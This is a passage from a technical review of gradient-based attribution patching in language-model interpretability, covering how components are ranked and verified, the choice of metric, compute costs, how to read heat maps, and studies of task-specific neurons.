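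It also helps to use each pair in both directions, so that each prompt serves once as the clean one. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching*, the write-up that introduced the method, that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit for John by about 1 relative to Mary, when the whole logit difference is about 3. This bias drops out of a patching effect, because the effect is a difference between two runs. But the bias also makes prompts with the answer John more likely to pass the filter, and using both directions corrects that imbalance.

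### Choosing the metric

A gradient screen needs a metric with a useful derivative, which rules out accuracy. A tiny change in one activation almost never changes which answer ranks first, so the gradient of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere. Accuracy can be used only later, at verification.

Log-probability has a derivative, but it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If only Mary and John have any real probability, then for any activation $a$

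$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{Mary}}}{\partial a} = (1 - p_{\text{Mary}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. Suppose $p_{\text{Mary}} = 0.99$, so that $m$ is about 4.6, and a patch lowers $m$ by 6. The log-probability falls by 1.61, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.06. With the logit difference as the metric, this source of error disappears.

On a single prompt the factor $1 - p_{\text{Mary}}$ is the same for every component, so it doesn't change the ranking. But when scores are averaged over prompts, a prompt on which the model is 60% sure gets 40 times the weight of one on which it is 99% sure, so a few hard prompts can dominate the average. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless used log-probability, because they were concerned that the logit difference might favour gradient methods, since it is linear in the logits, and that it depends on which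 wrong answer the researcher picks. When they compared metrics on IOI in a 12-billion-parameter model, they found that the choice made little difference. However, their prompts were very alike, and uneven weighting probably does more harm in a mixed set.

Raw probability can also miss a head that works against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda found. They patched clean activations into corrupted prompts, where the clean answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, however harmful the head. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, which put the lower threshold at −0.027. The harmful head scored −0.022 and went undetected, although they did detect it with the logit difference.

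Verification can use several metrics, because a single patched forward pass is enough to compute them all. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric. The gradient step, by contrast, needs another backward pass for each additional metric.

### From activations to a ranking

The procedure in pseudocode, for patching from corrupted to clean:

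```
# keep pairs where the right answer leads on both prompts
usable = [p for p in candidates
          if correct(p.clean) and correct(p.corrupted)]
selection, held_out = split(usable)     # no shared names or templates

signed, absolute = 0, 0                 # one running total per component
for p in selection:
    a_clean, m = forward(p.clean)       # cache activations, compute metric
    a_corr,  _ = forward(p.corrupted)   # cache activations
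    g = gradient(m, a_clean)            # one backward pass
    s = sum((a_corr - a_clean) * g)     # over positions and vector entries
    signed   += s / len(selection)
    absolute += abs(s) / len(selection)

for c in top(absolute, 50):             # verification
    effect[c] = average over held_out of
                metric(clean, with c at its corrupted value) - metric(clean)
```

For a head, the cached value is its output vector. For a neuron, Kramár and colleagues use the value after the activation function, because the metric is closer to linear in that value. In gated MLP blocks, the natural value to cache is the product of the two projections, with the activation function applied to one of them, because this product scales the neuron's output vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for gated blocks.

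Researchers have to keep the signs of the scores when adding them over positions. Nanda points out that a linear estimate is additive, so the estimate for patching a head at every position at once is the sum of the estimates for each position. Taking absolute values first would give a total that doesn't estimate the effect of any intervention. Researchers who want to know at which positions a head matters can score each position separately. If their templates differ in length, they have to match positions by role ("the repeated name", "the last word"), because the seventh token means something different in each template.

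The pseudocode averages both the signed scores and their absolute values over prompts, because comparing the two averages reveals components whose effects cancel across prompts. Keeping running totals instead of storing every pair's values also saves memory. For a model with 458,752 neurons and 20-token prompts, storing both sets of activations and the gradients would take about 55 MB per prompt pair at two bytes per number, or 55 GB for 1,000 pairs.

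### Cut-off and verification

A ranking has no natural cutoff. The two-standard-deviation rule is simple, but a few very large effects can raise the threshold above moderate ones. Suppose that 3 of 144 heads have an effect of 1, two have an effect of 0.25 and the rest have none. The threshold is then about 0.31, so the rule misses the two moderate heads. Without the three large heads, the threshold would be 0.06.

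Han and colleagues instead take a fixed share, the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, and repeat the analysis with shares from 0.05% to 5%. A conclusion that holds across this hundredfold range doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.1%. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) doesn't use a single cut-off. It ablates the top $k$ heads for every $k$ from zero to half of all heads, and compares the logit difference with that after ablating $k$ random heads. Plotting both curves for 1,024 heads and 1,000 prompts takes about a million forward passes. Doubling $k$ each time, from 1 to 512, takes 20,000 and still shows their general shape.

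Verification should use the same intervention that the score estimates. If the score extrapolates from the clean prompt towards the corrupted activation, verification means patching that corrupted activation into the clean prompt. A different intervention can also check whether the result depends on the method. Han and colleagues replaced their top neurons' activations with values from the other prompt, then obtained similar results with mean and zero ablation. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) scored heads for 50 translation phenomena in four models and four language directions. They checked the scores on three models and two language directions by raising the attention between the relevant tokens and measuring the effect. Verifying only a subset is a reasonable compromise in a very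 large screen, but the gradient is then the only evidence for the untested combinations.

The top heads should be verified on prompts that were not used to select them. Suppose none of 1,024 heads has any effect, and sampling noise gives each average score a standard error of 0.05. The highest score will still be around 0.16, because it is the largest of 1,024 random numbers. Patching the top heads on the same prompts corrects the error of the linear estimate, but the selection still favours heads that scored high on those prompts by chance. Patching them on new prompts corrects both errors and takes about the same amount of compute. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* splits its prompts in this way and adds random heads as a control.

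The two halves of the split should also use different names and templates. If both halves use the same sentence with the names shuffled, a head that only responds to that sentence will pass.

### What the screen costs

The totals in the table are for 1,000 prompt pairs and a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons each. A full sweep patches each component separately on every pair, while the compute needed for the gradient screen doesn't depend on the number of components. The totals use Nanda's estimate that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

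| | 1,024 heads | 458,752 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full sweep, patched forward passes | 1,024,000 | 458,752,000 |
| Gradient screen, forward passes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Gradient screen, backward passes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Verifying the top 50 one at a time, forward passes | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Screen and verification, in forward passes | about 54,000 | about 54,000 |
| Saving over the full sweep | 19 times | 8,500 times |

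(Fresh prompts for verification add 2,000 forward passes for their unpatched runs.)

For heads, verification takes over 90% of the compute, so the time saved depends almost entirely on how many heads are verified. At 100 forward passes a second, the screen with verification takes nine minutes and the full sweep takes just under three hours. Many research groups can spare three hours, and a sweep on 100 pairs would take only 17 minutes, so a gradient screen of whole heads is convenient but not necessary for a model of this size.

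For neurons, the full sweep would take 53 days at the same speed, so some approximation is necessary. Fifty neurons are also a very small sample, about one in 9,000. The top 0.1% would be 459 neurons, and verifying them one at a time on 1,000 prompts takes 459,000 forward passes. Ablating all 459 together takes only 1,000 passes and also captures redundancy within the group, but it doesn't show which neurons were responsible for the effect.

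Scoring each position separately multiplies the compute needed for a sweep by the length of the prompt, but the gradient screen needs no more compute than before. For GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads at each of 100 positions, Nanda estimates that the screen reduces compute by a factor of 30,000, not counting verification.

### Why verification can't recover missed components

Suppose that 20 of the 1,024 heads matter and the gradient score ranks 17 of them in its top 50, so 34% of that list is correct. Verifying all 50 heads removes the 33 false positives, which have almost no effect when patched. Apart from measurement noise, every head left on the list matters. But the list still lacks three important heads, and the verified results don't show that they are missing.

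Nanda therefore considers false negatives much more serious than false positives in a screen. Kramár and colleagues apply the same priority when they measure efficiency by counting the forward passes needed to verify all $K$ components with the largest true effects. If a screen ranks 19 of the top 20 components near the top but ranks the last one 900th, verifying all 20 takes 900 verifications.

A longer list helps only if the missing heads rank just below the cut-off. A head whose score is near zero because of a saturated attention weight could rank anywhere below it. Testing 50 of the other 974 heads at random has only a 15% chance of finding any of the three missing heads. For heads, the best remedy is a full sweep on a subset of the prompts, which takes 102,400 forward passes for 100 pairs.

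For neurons, Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical check. They set aside the components with the highest scores and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with a small probability (1% or 3% in their tests of this kind of sampling). They then compare the average effect of subsets with and without each component. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the screen missed. Because every run draws a new prompt pair and tests many components at once, the check takes much less compute over a large prompt set than patching components one at a time. But it assumes that effects roughly add up, and it will usually miss two redundant neurons because they rarely land in the same small subset.

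A large prompt set makes some false negatives less likely, because cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects tends to depend on the particular prompt pair and so distorts an average over many pairs less. Saturation, however, can persist across a whole set. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when screening prompt sets. For the queries and keys of attention heads, they recommend recomputing the softmax exactly before applying the gradient.

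### How the prompt set shapes the ranking

Adding more pairs doesn't always add variety. Kramár and colleagues' IOI set has 120 pairs, built from one template and six names. Each clean prompt uses only two of the names, so there are 30 different clean prompts, each matched with four corrupted ones. Extending such a set to 1,000 names would make the averages more precise, but they would still apply to only one sentence template. If the template always puts the right answer first, a head that copies the first name in any sentence will look like an IOI head. Varying the order of the names rules out that explanation, and varying the verbs and clauses rules out others.

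Varied prompts also dilute the average effect of specialised components. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to one particular name. In a set with six names, such a component's average effect is about a sixth of its effect on its own name, and with a hundred names it is close to zero. That is fine for studying how the model performs IOI in general, but not for studying why it fails on one name. A narrow set, however, can make a component look simpler than it is. Nanda describes a head in a four-layer model that continued repeated text in one part of a task and attended to the previous token in another. Prompts covering only one part would have shown only one of these functions.

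Longer prompts activate components that have little to do with the task. To study the choice between "a" and "an", Kramár and colleagues first tried prompts without examples, but small models did poorly. Adding one example of each article improved performance a great deal, though the order of the two examples still affected it, in no consistent direction. With examples in the prompt, a head that attends to them may score as highly as one that represents the sound of the next word. Using both orders equally often at least keeps the ranking from reflecting one arbitrary order.

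If a screen keeps only the prompts that the model answers correctly, its results apply only to those prompts. The filter removes the prompts on which components that push the model toward wrong answers have most of their influence. Without a filter, the average mixes prompts that show the behaviour with prompts that don't. GPT-2 XL, for example, answered only 49% of Zhang and Nanda's 145 factual pairs correctly. A very strict filter can also make a gradient screen less accurate, because attention is probably saturated more often when the model answers confidently, and gradients underestimate effects most when attention is saturated. When comparing several models, it is better to use only the pairs that all of them answer correctly, because separate filters would give each model a different test.

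Researchers need a control task to tell whether a component is specific to the task being studied, because even a well-matched prompt pair doesn't show this. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially damages one task and does very little damage to unrelated ones. Under this definition, a head that is indispensable to both tasks is not task-specific, so using a control task can exclude important components. The model also has to perform the control task well enough for a drop in performance to be visible.

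How specific a component looks depends on how similar the control task is to the target task. Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for each of their 46 tasks and tested the model on each of the other 45. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain (language, formal, social or physical reasoning) and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. So neurons selected for one kind of addition problem would probably look much more specific to it with grammar as the control than with addition in another format.

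## What a heat map of scores shows

Papers usually show attention head scores as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each head, where darker cells mark higher scores. For GPT-2 small, the map has 144 cells. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so only the order of the rows is meaningful. A dark horizontal band may therefore reflect something about depth, but a vertical stripe is a coincidence.

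With attribution patching, the number behind the colour of head $h$ is typically

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{t} g_{i,t}\cdot d_{i,t}\Big| ,$$

where $i$ runs over the $N$ prompt pairs and $t$ over token positions, $g$ is the gradient and $d$ is the change in the head's output. A cell is thus an average, over one set of prompts, of an estimated effect on one metric. With 1,000 pairs and five positions that can differ, it condenses 5,000 numbers into one.

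### What the average leaves out

A dark cell doesn't show what the head computes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines three heads of Llama-3.2-3B that a gradient method selected for all six tasks in the study. From the last position, one of them puts 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token. This is typical of an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on a token with little content. Another head puts 74% on the body of the prompt, and on IOI prompts nearly half of its attention goes to the names.

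The same head can also have different effects on different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes city-related words when the task is to name a country's capital and company-related words when the task is to name a product's maker. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that even within a single task, IOI, one of GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads responds to quite different input signals depending on which of the two names comes first.

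The cells also don't show how heads interact. Suppose an early head affects the answer only through its effect on a late head, and patching either one lowers the logit difference by 2. Both cells are dark, but patching both heads together still lowers it by only 2, because the cells measure the same effect at two points along one path. When two heads are redundant, patching one has little effect while the other is intact, so both look unimportant.

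A heat map of average scores also hides variation between prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored the connections between components separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their template. The most important connections overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between the groups. An average over both groups would show both sets of connections, as if the model used them together.

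Two heat maps that look different are weak evidence that the model solves the task in two ways until someone tests the components from each map on the other map's prompts. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 sets of connections from five small Pythia models on a copying task, using common tokens for some sets and rare ones for others. The sets differed, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the performance. Wu and colleagues varied the template instead of token frequency, so the two results are compatible.

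### Three heads, four rankings

The choice of average can reverse a ranking even when every score is exact. Suppose a model has three heads, and an effect is positive if the head raises the logit difference. The alternating head has an effect of +1 on one prompt and −1 on the next. The steady head has an effect of +0.1 on every prompt. The rare head has an effect of +20 on one prompt in 200 and 0 on the others.

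| Head | Mean | Mean absolute value | Median | Largest absolute value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternating | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steady | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 20 |

The steady and rare heads tie by the mean, and the alternating head looks useless. The alternating head is ten times as important as either of the others by the mean absolute value. Only the steady head looks important by the median, while the rare head is far ahead by the largest value. The mean is the natural choice for deleting heads without lowering average performance. Finding every head that takes part in the task requires the mean absolute value, and probably the largest value too.

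Two more numbers per head are enough to tell the three apart. One is the cancellation ratio, which Kramár and colleagues define for effects $e_i$ as

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i e_i\right|}{\sum_i |e_i|} .$$

The first measure is 1 for the alternating head and 0 for the other two. They report frequent cancellation between IOI prompts. The second is the standard deviation over prompts, which is 0 for the steady head and about 1.4 for the rare one.

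The rare head's score also depends on which prompts are sampled. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of the prompts on which the head matters, in which case the head scores 0 by any of these measures. If the sample contains exactly one, the head's mean score is 0.2, twice that of the steady head.

Taking absolute values before averaging also has a drawback, because noise no longer cancels out. Suppose a head has no systematic effect, but its scores on single prompts follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.125. Its mean score approaches 0 as the prompt set grows, but its mean absolute score stays at about 0.1, the same as the steady head's.

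Scores for individual prompts are worth keeping because an average over all prompts can hide how the scores relate to accuracy. For each arithmetic problem, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) adds up the scores of the MLP units that matter most when the problem is written in digits. When this sum is low, the models get almost no problems right, and accuracy rises with the sum.

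### A median of masking effects

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose the median because of prompts like the rare head's. They wanted to remove weights from two older models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, without damaging their reasoning. They scored each head by direct intervention, setting its output to zero and measuring how much the loss increased on problems from three reasoning benchmarks. Masking a head occasionally made the loss jump on a few problems, and those few could decide the head's rank if the scores were plain means. So they split the problems into three or five subsets, estimated the effect on each subset and took the median of the estimates.

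Taking the median over subsets differs from taking it over single prompts. In their main experiments, Sheth and colleagues used 128 problems per benchmark and three subsets, which makes 128 problems per subset if the subsets are equal. A jump on a single problem affects only one subset, so the median removes it. The rare head matters for one problem in 200. With random subsets, there is a 54% chance that at least two of the three contain no such problem, which gives the head a score of 0. Otherwise its score is at least 0.16, although its true mean is 0.1. Sheth and colleagues report that the mean gave less stable rankings and sometimes large drops in accuracy, but they observed this in development runs and give no figures.

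In the heat map for Llama-3, the dark cells are mainly in layers 11–14 and at the two ends of the network (layers 0–2 and 30–31), while layers 15–27 are pale. In the one for Mistral, the dark cells are concentrated in layers 0–5, and the overall pattern is more even. In both models, fewer than 20% of heads have high scores.

They suggest that pruning guided by these scores helps Mistral less because its map is more even. Their results support this only in part. With 20% of its weights removed this way, Llama-3 scored 70.8% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, compared with 43.9% using Wanda, a method that ranks weights by their size and the activations they multiply. Mistral's results with the two methods differed by no more than 1.5 points on any benchmark. But on grade-school mathematics Llama-3 did worse than with Wanda (65.4% against 72.1%), and with half the weights removed, only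 Mistral did better than with Wanda on all three benchmarks.

The maps also differ from the signed scores that guide the pruning, because they show absolute values. A head whose removal sharply lowers the loss would be dark on the map but get the least protection from pruning.

### Signs, scales and sums

A signed map avoids this confusion if the reader knows which sign means "helpful". Lu, Chu and colleagues studied models that reason about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there (*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, 2025). They scored each head by its gate gradient, $S = \partial L/\partial g$, where $L$ is the loss on the next token. Since a lower loss is better, a negative $S$ marks a head that supports the token and a positive $S$ marks one that works against it. The signs would be reversed if the metric were the logit difference.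 Their heat maps use $|S|$, so a supporting head and an equally strong opposing head have the same colour. Each map covers one token in one answer.

Lu and colleagues use the maps to explain why their method works, which multiplies the outputs of selected heads by a constant of up to 1.3 or 1.4, depending on the model. In one example, an image contained a text that named Brezhnev, and the question was whether the text was addressed to Gorbachev. The original model output "yes". The modified model output "no", and its map was darker in layers 10–23. Lu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning heads prevented the error. But a gate gradient is the gradient times the head's output, so multiplying the output by 1.3 raises the score by 30% if the gradient stays the same, even if the head does nothing useful.

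A more basic problem is that the gates, according to the paper's description, act after the matrix that combines the heads' outputs into one vector. Cutting this vector into equal slices doesn't separate the heads, because every head contributes to every slice. If the code matches the description, no cell in the heat map corresponds to a single head. Sheth and colleagues masked heads before this matrix, where their outputs are still separate.

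One extreme cell can make the rest of a map look empty. If the scale runs from 0 to 20, a head with the next-highest score of 0.5 gets only 2.5% of the full colour. Extreme scores occur in practice because removing certain components breaks the model on almost any task. A researcher can cap the scale at, say, the 99th percentile and print the values of the cells above it. Extreme scores also distort calculations. Sheth and colleagues rescale their scores linearly into protection factors, from 1 for the lowest score to 10 for the highest. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 become factors of 1, 5.5 and 10. If a fourth head has a score of 5, the first three factors become 1, 1.18 and 1.36, so pruning hardly distinguishes between those heads.

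Some maps show each score divided by the total for its layer, one of two normalisations that Lu and colleagues describe. A layer with scores of 8, 1 and 1 then looks identical to one with scores of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, so colours are comparable only within a row. The other normalisation divides each score by the total for the whole model, which preserves all the ratios within a map. But every map then has the same total, so a head may look darker in one map than in another only because the other heads are weaker.

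The usual reason to normalise by layer is that gradients can change size with depth. If each layer makes the gradient 10% larger during backpropagation, the gradient is about 17 times as large after 30 layers, and a map of gradient norms will be darkest in the early layers whatever the heads do. The correction is less necessary for attribution patching, because its scores are in units of the metric at every depth, and normalising them by layer mostly removes real differences.

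Scores can also be normalised by prompt. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* rescales its metric to be 1 on the original problem (such as 44 + 22) and 0 on the version with the sign flipped, which puts easy and hard problems on a common scale before averaging. But a component that changes the unscaled metric by 0.5 then scores 0.1 on a pair of prompts with a gap of 5, and 1 on a pair with a gap of 0.5. Pairs that the model barely distinguishes can therefore dominate the map, so it makes sense to exclude them.

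Scores can also cancel when they are added over positions. A head with an effect of +3 at one position and −3 at another gets a total of zero. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked connections between components on IOI in GPT-2 small, once by adding signed scores over positions and once by taking absolute values first. The two top-1% lists differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for the same method on different subsets of the data. Adding scores can also rank many small effects above one large effect. An effect of 0.1 at each of 20 positions totals 2, more than an effect of 1 at a single decisive position. When they used the largest absolute value over positions instead of the sum of absolute values, 17.5% of the top 1% changed.

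Haklay and colleagues treat both as errors, which is right when the goal is to find where in the prompt a connection matters. The signed sum is still the right estimate of the effect of patching a head at every position at once.

### What the legend should state

A reader can't recover any of these choices from the colours, so the legend has to give them: the intervention that the score estimates, the metric and its sign, the prompts, the order of summing and taking absolute values, any normalisation and the range of the colour scale. It should also say what the error bars measure. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles. It averages the zero-ablation effect of each of the 16 heads over five training runs and calls 12 of them significant at two standard errors. One of the other four has an effect of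 −0.113 ± 0.054, which is slightly more than two standard errors below zero, so the test presumably counts only positive effects. Showing whether a map depends on the choice of sentences would require errors over prompts rather than over training runs.

For the IOI screen, an adequate legend could read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> The heat map shows the estimated effect of patching each attention head of GPT-2 small from corrupted to clean, on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs from 15 templates. The model prefers the right name on both prompts of every pair. To get each cell's change in logit difference, we summed the signed scores over all positions for each pair, took the absolute value, and averaged over pairs. We did not normalise the scores. The colour scale stops at 1.5, and cells above it show their values. Standard errors over pairs are below 0.03. Outlines mark the 20 heads that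 we also patched directly, on new prompts.

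## Screens of language models on sets of tasks

A heat map for one task can't show whether its dark cells are specific to that task, so researchers run the same screen on several tasks and compare the results. Recent studies have used from three to 46 tasks, and most report that language models have specialised neurons. The strength of the evidence depends largely on whether they only compared lists of top-scoring neurons or also switched off one task's neurons and tested the model on the other tasks.

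### From dispensable heads to knowledge neurons

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the gate gradient to decide which attention heads to prune. They found that many heads were unnecessary and that some layers worked with a single head. Pruning relies on the low scores, which mark heads that can be removed. Researchers who want to explain a model look at the high scores instead, and they need a high score to mean that a component matters specifically for the task.

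In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons that store single facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of. They scored neurons with integrated gradients from a zero baseline, kept the ones that often scored high, and checked these by suppressing or amplifying them. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists later searches that take the same approach to find neurons linked to social bias, particular languages and culture.

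Researchers disagree about whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) report in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that later researchers questioned whether the interventions localise knowledge or act through more diffuse mechanisms. A neuron that simply makes the word "France" more likely would score high on the question about Paris, and suppressing it would make the right answer less likely. The same would happen on any other question with the answer France, so only tests on other questions can distinguish such a neuron from one that stores the fact. Onami and colleagues complain that studies of this kind often lack controls from other domains.

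### Switching off the top scorers

Onami and colleagues tested seven open models, with about 4 to 20 billion parameters, on seven tasks: Chinese, US and Swiss law, school mathematics, medicine, everyday physics and translation. They scored each MLP neuron and each entry of the attention queries, keys and values by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability, averaged over a training split. They then set the top-scoring 0.5% of these units (1,305 to 9,338, depending on the model) to zero on test questions.

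Suppressing the selected units reduced accuracy to almost zero. Qwen3-14B fell from 86.4% to 0.2% on the mathematics problems, whereas zeroing an equal number of random units left it at 84.7%. But some of these scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. The physics test, PIQA, offers two answers per question, so a model that knew no physics could still get about half the questions right by guessing, yet Qwen3-8B fell from 78.8% to 0.0%. The suppression probably damaged something more basic, such as the ability to answer in the expected form.

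The random control also suggests a problem with the form of the answers. Accuracy after random suppression differs from the baseline by more than 10 percentage points in 20 of the 49 combinations of model and test, although Onami and colleagues describe the two as almost identical. In 13 of those 20, the model did better with random units suppressed. GPT-OSS-20B had a baseline of only 11.2% on PIQA, far below guessing. Its accuracy rose to 38.9% with random units suppressed, and to 23.1% with the top-scoring units suppressed. Where the baseline is high, suppressing the top-scoring units lowers accuracy by much more than random suppression changes it, so the score does find influential units, but it's less clear what they influence.

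*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of this metric that would explain the collapse. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.2, the wrong options 0.2 in total and all other words 0.6. If removing a neuron halves the probability of every option, the right option drops to 0.1 and the neuron looks important. But the right option still has half of the options' total probability, so their relative probabilities haven't changed. Li and colleagues therefore measure the probability of the right option relative to the other three.

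NeuronLLM scores neurons by integrated gradients with 16 steps, using only five examples per task, each with the options in three different orders. The researchers tested it on three models from 2023 and four tasks: recognising names, finding phrases, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. To lower performance, they silenced neurons with high scores and doubled the activations of neurons with strongly negative scores. To raise it, they did the reverse. They changed 100 neurons at a time, about 0.03% of the MLP neurons in LLaMA 2 7B, and evaluated each task on 300 questions.

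| Model | Relative fall in accuracy, NeuronLLM | Same, knowledge-neuron method | Relative rise in accuracy, NeuronLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 51.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 54.2% | 23.7% | 22.8% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 33.0% | 5.4% | 9.2% |

The figures are averages over the four tasks. Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect. The rise in accuracy is useful evidence because random damage rarely makes a competent model better at four tasks.

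Li and colleagues also claim that helpful and harmful neurons act against each other, because intervening on both kinds has a larger effect than intervening on one. In LLaMA 2 7B the fall was 51.4% for both, 42.1% for helpful neurons alone and 44.6% for harmful neurons alone. But they tried mixtures from all harmful to all helpful in steps of 10% and reported the largest fall. Because those mixtures include each kind alone, the reported fall can't be smaller than the fall for either kind, even if the two kinds don't interact.

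Small effects are harder to interpret than collapses in performance. Cavus and colleagues tested an earlier claim that a handful of neurons drive hallucination, which means giving false answers as if they were true. They used Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with 2,000 questions from each of three question sets. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. Instead of using a gradient score, they trained a sparse classifier on the neurons' activity to distinguish the two groups. It gave nonzero weight to between two and ten of the 348,160 neurons, depending on the model, the question set and the run. On biomedical questions, Gemma's classifier correctly ranked a pair of samples, one hallucinated and one correct, about 97% of the time.

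Setting the nine selected neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions only slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting nine random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their p-value (below 0.001) compares the model with the selected neurons at zero to the intact model. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. Even if the neurons caused hallucination, accuracy would not necessarily rise without them, because the judging rule counts a refusal as wrong and a model that declined to answer instead of inventing something would score no better.

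Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons do very little on any given task. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, between several ways of choosing the same number of neurons. Its own method, HONES, uses no gradients. HONES first replaces each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and keeps the 25 or 30 heads whose replacement hurts performance most. It then ranks each MLP neuron by how much its direct contribution to the right answer shrinks when one of these heads is replaced. The paper tests HONES on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 7,000 images to find the neurons and 3,000 others to test them.

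| How the top 1% of neurons was chosen | Fall on visual questions, LLaVA | Fall on visual questions, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Direct contribution to the logits | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Patching neurons in groups | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| A gradient score (QRNCA) | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

The gradient score did slightly better than patching in groups and was faster, taking 46.5 seconds per question on LLaVA against 82.4 for patching in groups and 8.3 for HONES. Part of the advantage of HONES comes from its choice of heads. When random heads were used instead, the average fall over four tasks on LLaVA was 6.9% rather than 18.4%.

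### What overlap between lists can show

To support claims of specialisation, researchers often start by comparing the lists of top-scoring neurons for different tasks. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Han and colleagues calculated it for pairs of their 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, with 204 to 2,664 prompt pairs per task. They scored neurons by attribution patching at the last position and listed the top 0.1% for each task, counting only positive scores. The average index was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Since the lists are equally long, two lists share roughly 23% of their entries within a domain and 6% across domains.

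Both figures are far above chance, but chance is a very low standard. Two random lists of this kind would share well under 1% of their entries, so even grammar and physics tasks are likely to have more neurons in common than that. Cavus and colleagues found four neurons in common between their lists for trivia and biomedical questions, and the probability of this happening by chance is $2.4 \times 10^{-17}$. Yet the lists had ten and eight entries, so at least half of each list was missing from the other, and no neuron was on all three of their lists.

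A better comparison is the overlap between two lists of neurons for the same task. When Cavus and colleagues resampled their data and repeated the selection, the average Jaccard index was 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions. Compared with these values, the index of 0.29 between trivia and biomedical questions looks fairly high. Without this comparison, a reader can't tell whether two lists differ because the tasks use different neurons or because either list would change on new prompts.

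Some of this instability comes from the sparse classifier. Of the 22 neurons it selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a sparse classifier tends to keep one and drop the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Gradient screens score each neuron separately, so they don't force this choice. Their lists may therefore be more stable, but that would need to be tested separately.

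Overlap can also reflect the wording of the prompts. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the 46 tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and compared the clusters with the tasks' four domains, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. These clusters scored 0.78, while clusters based on the similarity of the prompts' sentence embeddings scored 0.39. In a regression that included sentence similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted more overlap, but the coefficient was 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures of similarity. Similar content seems to explain a good part of the overlap, but not all of it.

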